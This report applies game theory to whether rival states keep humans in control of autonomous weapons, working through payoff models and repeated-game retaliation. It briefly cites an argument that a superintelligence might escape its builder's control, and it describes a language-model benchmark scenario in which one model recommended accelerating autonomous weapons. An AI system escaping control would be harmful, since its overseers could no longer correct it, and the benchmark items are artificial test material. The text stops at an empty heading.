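# Game-theoretic models of mutual restraint on autonomous weapons

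## What are states choosing between, and how can a game describe the choice?

Game-theoretic models of mutual restraint on autonomous weapons are simple mathematical descriptions of a choice that rival states face. A state can keep a human decision in each use of lethal force, or it can let machines select and attack targets. How well either option serves it depends partly on what its rival does, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. Scholars of international relations have long used the same handful of games to study nuclear arsenals, arms races and treaties. Applied to autonomous weapons, the games help examine what could stop two rivals from holding back even if both would be better off doing so.

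### What counts as an autonomous weapon

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Expert talks in Geneva on possible rules will continue for another two years after a conference in November 2026 (Anews). Writers on the subject often borrow from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. This report uses the same definition.

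Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what its operator does. Its technical sophistication matters little, as an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing explains. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could already detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A far more advanced armed drone does not meet it if a remote pilot picks every target.

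Human control comes in degrees. What the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Under the Pentagon's directive, a given formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general do not. Academics describe such weapons as having a human "in the loop". Software may still search for targets, track them, rank them, time the shot and steer the final approach, so long as the operator decides what to hit. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and detonate on their own.

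An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop the attack. The Pentagon counts this as a kind of autonomous weapon. It also counts as one in the games here, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody steps in.

Other weapons operate with nobody able to intervene. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, may be one. It is a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target to dive on) and can reportedly choose and strike targets even where jamming has cut the radio link. However, the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but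 STM, the manufacturer, rejects that reading. Outsiders often cannot tell how involved a human was in a particular strike.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes defensive weapons, fixed in place or mounted on ships and trailers, that have long been able to identify, track and engage incoming missiles and mortar shells without human approval, because a human could not react in time. These weapons fire at objects rather than people and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call them "automatic" and reserve "autonomous" for systems that would operate for long periods in open surroundings against many kinds of target, including people. They concede that the distinction is not always clear, for instance when a defensive system fires back at the source of an attack.

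American policy makes a similar allowance. The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. Any realistic pact of restraint would probably exempt such defences too, so the choice in the games concerns other autonomous weapons.

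The same hardware could often operate either autonomously or under human control. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each engagement. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity and a decision to let it act. The games model that decision, which the United States has left open. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the United States does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. The actual standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for weapons that select their own targets.

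The American definitions may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days. No revised text was publicly known by early December. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Under that definition, a state could hand the decision to kill to software without buying new weapons.

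### Players, moves and payoffs

In Crawford's *Lecture Slides* (2013), a game is a situation in which a person's outcome depends on other people's decisions as well as his own. The players here are two rival states. Each can restrain, by keeping a human decision in each engagement, or delegate, by letting the machine select and engage targets. Neither can bind the other, and each chooses without knowing for sure what the other will do.

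Two players with two moves each produce four outcomes. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one state, based on everything that state cares about, including military strength, money, its soldiers' lives and the risk of a war nobody wanted. In each cell of the table, the first letter is the payoff to the state on the left and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival delegates |
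|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **State delegates** | T, S | P, P |

The letters stand for the payoffs' traditional names. T (temptation) goes to a state that delegates while its rival restrains, and S (the "sucker's payoff") goes to that rival. Each state gets R (reward) if both restrain and P (punishment) if both delegate. Only the order of the four payoffs matters here; the payoff model in the next section breaks them down into gains and losses.

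A move is dominant if it is better than the alternatives whatever the other side does, and a state that has one can ignore its rival's intentions. Where no move is dominant, each state has to think about what the other is likely to do, and game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines this as a set of strategies that are best responses to each other. In the table, that is a pair of choices where neither state can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome can still be bad for both.

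Two comparisons are enough to find the equilibria. If the rival restrains, the state gets R for restraining and T for delegating, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium when R is larger than T. If the rival delegates, the state gets S for restraining and P for delegating, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium when P is larger than S. If T is larger than R and S is larger than P, one state delegates and the other restrains in equilibrium. Whether R is larger than P does not affect the equilibria, but it determines whether the two states would want a pact.

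### Five ways to rank the outcomes

The order of the four letters depends on what one assumes about the benefits and drawbacks of delegation, and five orders cover most of the debate.

| Game | Ordering | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both delegate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both delegate |
| Assurance game (narrow sense) | R > P > T > S | Both restrain, or both delegate |
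| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One delegates and the other restrains, either way round |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both delegate |

The table covers only cases where both states rank the outcomes alike. It also leaves out the equilibria of the stag hunt, the assurance game and chicken in which states choose at random with fixed probabilities.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare rank the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If the rival restrains, a state gets 3 by restraining and 4 by delegating. If the rival delegates, it gets 1 by restraining and 2 by delegating. Delegating is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. Both states therefore delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This result doesn't depend on mistrust, because a state would delegate even if it were certain that its rival would restrain.

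Deadlock leads to the same behaviour for a different reason. Each state would rather both sides delegate than both restrain, perhaps because it believes autonomous weapons will save its soldiers' lives whatever the enemy fields. Neither state regrets the result, so neither would gain from a treaty requiring restraint. An observer who saw only that both states had delegated could not tell which of the two games they were in.

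In the stag hunt, delegation is no longer dominant. The game is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hare is worth less than a share of the stag, but it is safe, so each hunter does best to do what the other does. A state with these preferences likewise does best to restrain if its rival restrains and to delegate if its rival delegates.

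Altmann and Sauer recount that in March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Taken at face value, his statement fits a stag hunt, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same thing, so it does little to show which game applies.

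Many authors use "stag hunt" and "assurance game" as synonyms, and the encyclopedia article *Stag hunt* lists "assurance game", "coordination game" and "trust dilemma" as other names for the game or its variants. In Rousseau's story, T equals P because a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, but the MIT slides put T above P. This report uses "stag hunt" for the MIT ordering and reserves "assurance game" for games in which P is above T, so that delegating alone is worse than delegating together. A state might rank the outcomes that way if a lone delegator had to bear the world's condemnation by itself.

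The two games have the same equilibria, but a state that secretly plans to delegate has a motive to promise restraint falsely only in the stag hunt. There, it still prefers that its rival restrain, whereas in the narrow assurance game it prefers that its rival delegate too.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out that the game ranks outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma does, but with the two worst outcomes reversed. Mutual delegation is now the worst result for both states, as it might be if two automated forces could draw their governments into a war that neither had ordered. Each state's best move is the opposite of its rival's, so each wants to commit itself to delegation first and make the other back down. Fear of disaster makes restraint attractive only to the state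 that fails to do this.

### The security dilemma

Most of these models build on an older idea from international relations, which the German scholar John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that feels unsafe builds up its forces. Its neighbours cannot know whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so they build up theirs, and everyone ends up no safer than before, or less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when the two are hard to tell apart. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to set off a similar process, because rivals hurry to get ahead, or at least not to fall behind, when a new technology seems to promise a clear military advantage. Each side watches the other but has to guess at what it cannot see.

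When states keep building weapons because neither can be sure that the other has stopped, the stag hunt describes their choice better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would keep building even if it were sure. Textbooks often treat the security dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma anyway. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides do so with the Cold War, in which this uncertainty kept the United States and the Soviet Union building weapons.

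The two games require different things of a pact on autonomous weapons. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pact would have to enforce restraint with a penalty large enough to leave a state worse off if it delegates alone, whereas in a stag hunt each state needs only enough trust that the other will hold back too.

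## Which payoffs make it a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game?

Commentators often call the choice over autonomous weapons a prisoner's dilemma. According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Prisoner's Dilemma of AI Militarism* (2025), all states would be better off if everyone agreed to limit these weapons, "but no one trusts the others to do so first". But distrust is the obstacle to restraint in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state would delegate even if it trusted its rival to hold back. Which game applies depends on whether a state would gain or lose by delegating while its rival holds back.

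### Breaking the payoffs into parts

The model below is this report's own. Its numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates of any real weapon's value. The model builds the payoffs from six parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Gain from being the only side to delegate | Drones that keep attacking under jamming while the rival's drones need a pilot |
| l | Loss from being the only side to restrain | Losing ground to a force that reacts faster |
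| m | Benefit of delegation whatever the rival does | Fewer soldiers on guard at a remote border |
| a | A state's own accident cost | Its weapons hit civilians or its own troops |
| x | Extra cost when both delegate | Two automated forces react to each other and start a battle nobody ordered |
| n | Penalty on a lone delegator | Sanctions or diplomatic isolation |

The benefit m is what remains after the state has paid for the weapons, so it can be negative. The other five parts are zero or more. Mutual restraint is the baseline, which means that R = 0 and the other three payoffs measure how much better or worse off a state would be:

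- T = g + m − a − n
- P = m − a − x
- S = −l

A state that delegates alone gains g and m but loses a to its own accidents and n to any penalty. If both delegate, the advantage g disappears, and each state keeps m but loses a and the extra loss x. A state that restrains alone loses l, which includes any harm from the rival's accidents. The penalty n covers only punishment that a state would escape if its rival delegated too. If the rest of the world would punish every delegator alike, that punishment is part of a.

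Four comparisons then settle which game the states are in:

- T > R when g + m > a + n. A state would delegate even if its rival restrained.
- P > S when l + m > a + x. A state would delegate if its rival delegated.
- P > R when m > a + x. A state prefers mutual delegation to mutual restraint.
- P > T when n > g + x. A state would rather delegate together with its rival than alone.

The starting numbers are g = 3, l = 6, m = 1, a = 2, x = 1 and n = 0. A lone delegator gets 3 + 1 − 2 − 0 = 2. If both states delegate, each gets 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. A state that restrains alone gets −6. The order is therefore T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

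### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes a single number and leaves the other five at their starting values.

| Change | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| a from 2 to 5 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| n from 0 to 5 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Assurance game (narrow sense) |
| x from 1 to 6 | 2 | 0 | −7 | −6 | Chicken |
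| m from 1 to 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −6 | Deadlock |
| a from 2 to 7 | −3 | 0 | −7 | −6 | Restraint is dominant |

With an accident cost of 5, a state that delegates alone still gains 4 from g and m together but loses more than that to its own accidents, so it would rather restrain as long as its rival does. If the rival delegated, the state would delegate too, because it loses 5 when both delegate and 6 when it restrains alone.

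A penalty of 5 on the lone delegator also removes the temptation, and it makes delegating alone worse than delegating together. If there is an extra loss of 6 when both delegate, each state still wants to be the only one to delegate, but would rather give way than have both delegate. If delegation brings a benefit of 4 whatever the rival does, both states do better by delegating together than by both holding back, so neither has a reason to want a pact.

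In the last row, accidents are so damaging that a state does best to restrain itself even when its rival delegates. Restraint then needs neither a treaty nor trust. This happens whenever a + n is larger than g + m and a + x is larger than l + m. The last row uses a = 7, but a = 5 and x = 3 together would also satisfy both conditions.

If only the accident cost a varies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when a is below 4 and a stag hunt when a is between 4 and 6. Above 6, restraint is dominant. If only the penalty n varies, the stag hunt begins at n = 2 and the narrow assurance game at n = 4. Reducing the military advantage g has the same effect as raising the accident cost, and the starting game becomes a stag hunt when g is below 1.

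The accident cost a can also represent a small chance of disaster. If delegation carries a probability p of a disaster of size D, then a = pD. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the temptation to delegate alone disappears once pD is above 4. This happens when the probability is above 10% for a disaster of size 40, or above 1% for one of size 400. Two governments could therefore agree about what the weapons can do in battle and still be in different games because one worries more about rare disasters.

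The loss from restraining alone, l, does not enter the comparison between T and R, so however large it is, it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This loss is usually central to arguments for delegation because it represents the fear of falling behind. With a = 5, raising l from 6 to 60 leaves T at −1 and R at 0, so a state would still restrain if it were sure that its rival would too. With the larger loss, however, it would want to be much more confident that its rival would restrain.

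The extra loss x arises only when both sides delegate, so it doesn't affect the comparison between mutual restraint and delegating alone. Such a danger makes a pact more valuable, but each state would still be tempted to break it. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only if the danger threatens a state that delegates alone.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*Arms Races*, a page from the online course Game Theory 101, gives the textbook explanation, in which an arms build-up is a prisoner's dilemma because weapons are expensive and benefit a state only if the other side has none. In the model, m is then zero or negative, and g is large enough to make up for it. With m = 0 and the other starting numbers unchanged, T is 1 and P is −3, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

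The textbook assumption is less convincing for weapons that replace soldiers, because a state may value these even if its enemy has them too. Arjun Uppal points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Centre for Land Warfare Studies, New Delhi, May 2026) that India, for example, could use autonomous weapons along its line with Pakistan to relieve troops of round-the-clock duty in harsh terrain. Such a benefit raises m and, if large enough, turns the game into deadlock.

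Uppal uses the prisoner's dilemma to model a border crisis between India and China. Each country can pre-empt, meaning strike first, or defend. A country scores 3 if it alone pre-empts, 2 if both defend, 1 if both pre-empt and 0 if it alone defends. (In one place he gives the lone defender 1, but the rest of his analysis uses 0.) Whatever the other does, each country does better by pre-empting, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2 if both had defended.

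Both countries in Uppal's crisis already have autonomous weapons and are deciding whether to attack, which is a different choice from the one between restraint and delegation. The same weapon can create one game when states build it and another when they use it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a nuclear example. Suppose that building a bomb lowers a state's payoff by 1 and that a state which builds one first can take 2 from its rival. Building alone then yields 1, building together −1 and abstaining alone −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But under a few assumptions, the essay treats the decision to fire the bombs as a stag hunt.

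Uppal's scores also have little to do with India or China, since he takes them from a general lecture on game theory. If China struck first, he argues, India's autonomous weapons would strike back at once, so China would score 1 instead of 3 and India 1 instead of 0. He concludes that escalation becomes more likely.

Uppal's revised scores suggest the opposite. If the rival defends, a country now gets 2 for defending and only 1 for pre-empting. If the rival pre-empts, it gets 1 either way, so striking first no longer brings a gain in either case. Uppal is worried because commanders would have less time to think and machines might misread what the other side is doing, but the scores leave out both factors. He wants India and China to reduce these risks with transparency measures and shared operating protocols, which would help in a stag hunt but would not remove the temptation to strike first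 in a prisoner's dilemma.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models, includes a prisoner's dilemma about whether to build autonomous weapons. The test gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios to see whether they would recommend what was best for both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The state's laboratories already fly prototype drones that can find and kill without human confirmation.

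If both states limit the weapons, they keep rough military parity. If the minister's state limits them and the rival secretly does not, the rival's swarms outmatch the piloted aircraft of the minister's state, and the minister takes the blame. If the minister's state accelerates alone, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both accelerate, they pay for an arms race and face a constant risk of misfires and miscalculation, though each is less vulnerable than if only the other had accelerated. When asked for advice, the model Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

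This is a prisoner's dilemma because the scenario mentions misfires only when both sides accelerate. In the model, those misfires count towards x, and a state that accelerates alone suffers no accidents. It even wins "major prestige at home and abroad", though another writer might have had other governments condemn it. If the lone accelerator's drones misfired too and its allies imposed sanctions, the same drones could produce a stag hunt or a narrow assurance game.

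Cobben and colleagues chose the game before the story. They had GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, judge which of six standard games might describe each risk in a public database of AI risks. They told it to be generous, since several games could fit the same risk. The model then wrote a story for every match, with the payoffs in the order that the game requires. Of the 604 risks that involved strategic interaction, it matched 501 to the prisoner's dilemma and 485 to the stag hunt, so it matched at least 382 to both.

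Cobben and colleagues use the label "stag hunt" for more than one payoff ordering. Their template for it ranks P above T, which makes it the narrow assurance game, but their final check on the payoffs accepts either order.

This method is a reasonable test of language models. It produces clear examples of each game, and two people who sorted 30 of the stories by game agreed on 26. But it cannot show how any government ranks the four outcomes, and Cobben and colleagues do not claim that it does.

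They also found that language models play differently when they see the payoffs without the story. When two copies of a model faced each other in the prisoner's dilemma stories, both defected in 32% of cases on average, compared with about 91% when they saw only the payoffs of the same games. Governments may not react as language models do, but the result is a reason to be careful with a bare table of payoffs, which can leave out considerations that would change the decision.

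Some research tries to work out what a state would lose through restraint. Wilmes (2024), in a journal of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, simulated an arms race in autonomous military systems and found that a leading power whose ethical standards demand more human control risks losing. This supports a large l, though the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. A large l shows only that a state would delegate if its rival did, which is true in a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

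### The case for a stag hunt or an assurance game

Writers who prefer the stag hunt argue that racing harms even the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability at almost every mental task, rather than about autonomous weapons. They start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race usually do, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

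The paper derives three dangers from these assumptions. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack to stop it. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own builder if the builder lost control of it. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy there.

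All three dangers threaten a state that races alone, so in the model they raise a and not just x. This is what the argument needs in order to reach a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table fits this description only if one reads the column player's payoff first.)

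They accept that a state might build the system anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. Each side's fear of the other is enough to start the race, even though neither would build if it trusted the other to hold back.

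The argument is harder to make for autonomous weapons. A swarm of drones could kill the wrong people or start a fight by mistake, but it is unlikely to overthrow the government that launched it. Without the threat of extinction, the harm from such accidents would have to outweigh a real military advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves suggest dealing with autonomous military drones in separate agreements. Whether autonomous weapons fit the stag hunt therefore depends on how often they would go wrong and how bad the results would be, and accident records are better evidence of that than an argument about superintelligence.

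The military advantage might also turn out to be small. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both sides suffered more as a result, and neither gained much. In the model this is a case of low g, where each side would have done better to hold back if it had been sure the other would too.

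The narrow assurance game requires a heavy penalty on whoever delegates alone, which could come from a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons. *Lessons From Game Theory About Humanizing Next-Generation Weapons* draws on that precedent to argue that international law and campaigners will influence autonomous weapons mainly through "imagination, not regulation". It presents the comparison as encouraging because, it argues, the world has overcome the dehumanising effects of nuclear weapons.

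A taboo would produce the narrow assurance game only if it penalized a state that delegated alone much more than two states that delegated together. The penalty would also have to exceed g + x, and therefore the military gain from being the only side to delegate. A penalty that large would be hard to impose through diplomatic disapproval. A smaller one can still be useful, because with the starting numbers any penalty between 2 and 4 produces a stag hunt.

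### What the "arms race" label assumes

Many people in the public debate speak of an "AI arms race", which suggests that states will delegate no matter what their rivals do. Scharre objects to the term, though he is discussing military AI as a whole and not only autonomous weapons. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which rivalry between two states makes their military spending grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year and sometimes by 20 to 25%, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, or roughly 0.7% of its budget, which Scharre concludes is far too little to count as an arms race.

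The figure is now old, and spending is a poor guide to which game the states are playing. A prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, and a state could be strongly tempted to delegate even if doing so cost almost nothing. Scharre's test shows that military AI had not set off a spending spiral by 2020, but not whether a state would keep humans in control if its rival did.

He prefers the term "security dilemma". As an example, he cites a question Robert Work asked in May 2016, when Work was deputy secretary of defense: if competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even bad ones, how would the United States respond? A government that would respond to a rival's delegation by delegating too ranks P above S. That ranking holds in every game in the table except chicken and the one where restraint is dominant. The 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned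 that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead implies the same ranking.

Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what a government would do if it were confident that its rival was holding back. Public statements rarely address this, and governments have an incentive to say they would hold back too. Their decisions about weapons are better evidence but are still hard to interpret.

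Scharre gives one reason why the temptation may be weaker than the race metaphor implies. Armed forces want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own troops, and both are reasons not to hand decisions to an unreliable machine. But he also warns that militaries can misjudge risks when they rush to field something new. If they believe they are in a race, they may cut testing short, which would make accidents more likely.

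Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reports that he has gone further and called treating AI as an arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. This can be true only if a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state delegates whatever it expects its rival to do, so talk of a race would not affect the outcome. In a stag hunt, such talk could lead each state to expect the other to delegate, and therefore to delegate too.

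Governments can lose by mistaking either game for the other. Suppose the true accident cost is 5 but both governments believe it is 2. They think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both delegate and get −5. If both had restrained, each would have got 0 and neither would have had a reason to cheat. Now suppose the true accident cost is 2 but one government believes it is 5. If it restrains, trusting its rival to do the same, and the rival delegates, it gets −6 instead of the −2 it would have got by delegating.

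## If it is a prisoner's dilemma, can repeated dealings sustain restraint?

With the starting numbers, two states that meet only once both delegate and get −2 each, even if both know that mutual restraint would have given them 0. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

*Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae 2015) attributes much of this result to the theory's assumptions, because game theory excludes promising and fair play as reasons for action in their own right. Lowering T for a government that dislikes breaking its word partly allows for such motives, but if T falls below R, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

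Rival states also deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that delegates today may face retaliation later. In the 1980s, political scientists used this idea to explain cooperation under "anarchy", their term for a world with no authority above states. The best-known work, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), calls the influence of later rounds on present choices "the shadow of the future".

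Repetition achieves nothing if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose a pact runs for ten years and the two states will have no dealings afterwards. In the tenth year, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both delegate. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so they have no reason for restraint then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The argument fails if nobody knows when the dealings will end, which Axelrod considers the more realistic case.

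### How much the future has to matter

Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the current one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 one round later and 0.81 two rounds later. A payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 10 in this case.

Now suppose that both states follow a rule of permanent retaliation: restrain until the other side delegates once, then delegate for ever. A state that keeps restraining gets R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − δ). A state that breaks the pact gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

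R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Axelrod gives the same condition, with the letter w in place of δ. With the starting numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so restraint can hold if each state values the next round at least half as much as the current one. The next table changes one part of the payoffs at a time, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma in every row.

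| Change | T | P | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Accident cost a from 2 to 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Penalty n from 0 to 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.33 |
| Extra loss x from 1 to 4 | 2 | −5 | 0.29 |
| Sole-delegator gain g from 3 to 5 | 4 | −2 | 0.67 |
| General benefit m from 1 to 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Sole-restrainer loss l from 6 to 60 | 2 | −2 | 0.50 |

The extra loss x discourages cheating only when the game is repeated, because a state that cheats now will suffer that loss in every later round.

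The benefit m has the opposite effect. The more a state gains from autonomous weapons whatever its rival does, the less it fears a future in which both have them. When m reaches 3, mutual delegation is as good as mutual restraint, so the threat of it deters neither state.

Amadae objects that this solution works only if the same two players repeat exactly the same game over an indefinite period, and military technology changes too fast for that. If both governments expected m to pass 3 in a particular year, they would expect restraint to end then, and the pact could unravel backward from that date, as it does from a known last round. Uncertainty about when the weapons will become that useful would make this less likely.

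### What war does to the future

Axelrod says later payoffs count for less because players prefer benefits sooner and because their dealings may end. One can therefore write δ as patience multiplied by the chance that the contest continues. If patience is 0.95 and each round carries a 10% chance of a war that ends the contest for good, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, well above the threshold of 0.5. If the chance of such a war is 50%, δ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and restraint fails.

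With these numbers, restraint breaks down once the chance of a decisive end exceeds about 47% per round, or about 21% with m = 2. Two governments that have kept a pact for decades could therefore abandon it in a crisis that raises this chance past the threshold, even if the weapons and their views of them haven't changed.

Axelrod was hopeful about the great powers because they can expect to deal with each other year after year, and his basic game assumes that neither player can eliminate the other. War puts both assumptions in doubt, but repeated dealings can continue during a war. In the trenches of the First World War, opposing units that faced each other for long periods often spared one another.

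The calculation also assumes that what happens after the repeated dealings end does not depend on what the two sides did before. This assumption favors restraint, since a state that is the only one delegating when war breaks out might win because of it. Suppose that state would gain an extra 120 from the outcome. A 10% chance of war then adds 12 to the temptation payoff, raising T from 2 to 14 and the threshold from 0.5 to 14/16, or 0.875. Restraint now fails even at a δ of 0.855.

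States can try to make the future count for more in present decisions. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses strategies for lengthening this "shadow of the future", and Axelrod recommends dividing an arms treaty into many small stages. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, took a similar approach after the 1973 war in the Middle East, when Israel withdrew from the Sinai in steps matched by Egyptian moves towards normal relations.

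Small stages help sustain restraint because δ is the weight each side gives to the next move, however soon it comes. Suppose a round with a δ of 0.475 is split into ten equal stages, each with a tenth of the payoffs and the same chance of ending the contest. The weight from one stage to the next is then about 0.93, and restraint holds again. But each side must be able to see what the other did in time to respond at the next stage, which late or uncertain detection would prevent.

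A long future may also make a pact harder to reach. According to Wikisum's *oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*, a set of anonymous reading notes, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that a long future can give states more reason to hold out for better terms. Two rivals who expect to live with a definition of "autonomous weapon" for thirty years have good reason to bargain hard over its wording.

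### Tit-for-tat and the misread incident

Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends restraint for good. For example, a drone might lose its radio link and hit a convoy that a human operator had chosen as the target. If the rival government wrongly concludes that software chose the target, it will start delegating such decisions to software in response. If each side has a 1% chance per round of making such a mistake about the other, the pact will end after about 50 rounds on average, although neither side broke it.

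Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. A state that follows it restrains in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the fourteen entries and won. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers knew the result of the first.

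For tit-for-tat to sustain restraint, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), so that a state can't gain by delegating forever, and at least (T − R)/(R − S), so that it can't gain by alternating between delegation and restraint. With the starting numbers, these fractions are 0.5 and 0.33, so the threshold is again 0.5.

A single misreading can still start a lasting cycle of retaliation. The mistaken state delegates in retaliation, its rival copies that move a round later, and the two then take turns delegating. Each gets 2 in one round and −6 in the next, an average of −2, which is no better than if both always delegated. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive each move. Defections became more common, but tit-for-tat still came first. This was partly because a second mistake often ended the retaliation that the first had started, though two governments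 could hardly rely on that happening.

Axelrod's remedy is to answer a violation with a slightly smaller response, or "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat", so that each reply is smaller than the one before and the retaliation dies down. He cites a proposal by the defence scholar Richard Betts that the United States should move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised.

States can also limit the damage by retaliating for a fixed time. After a violation, both states delegate for a set number of rounds and then return to restraint. With δ at 0.855, one such round lowers the violator's payoff by about 1.7, which is less than the 2 it gained. Two rounds lower it by about 3.2, which is enough to deter. If both sides react to a false alarm with two rounds of delegation, each loses 3.2, compared with 11.8 under permanent retaliation.

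A rival can exploit forgiveness. If a state ignores any violation that brings its rival less than 0.2, the rival can take almost that much in every round without punishment. At the same δ, these gains add up to nearly 1.4, most of what the rival would get from one open breach. The rival might, for example, leave a human supervisor in place but give them only a second or two to stop each attack.

Axelrod's tournaments convinced him that one should respond promptly to a violation, though he had begun the project believing that one should be slow to anger. The longer a violation goes unanswered, the more likely the other side is to conclude that it can gain from violations. He thought the United States should respond early when the Soviet Union tested the limits of arms agreements, before the violations accumulated and required a response large enough to cause more trouble. For autonomous weapons,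 too, a prompt and limited response looks better than patience or permanent retaliation, provided the state has first checked what happened.

### Would a state retaliate in kind?

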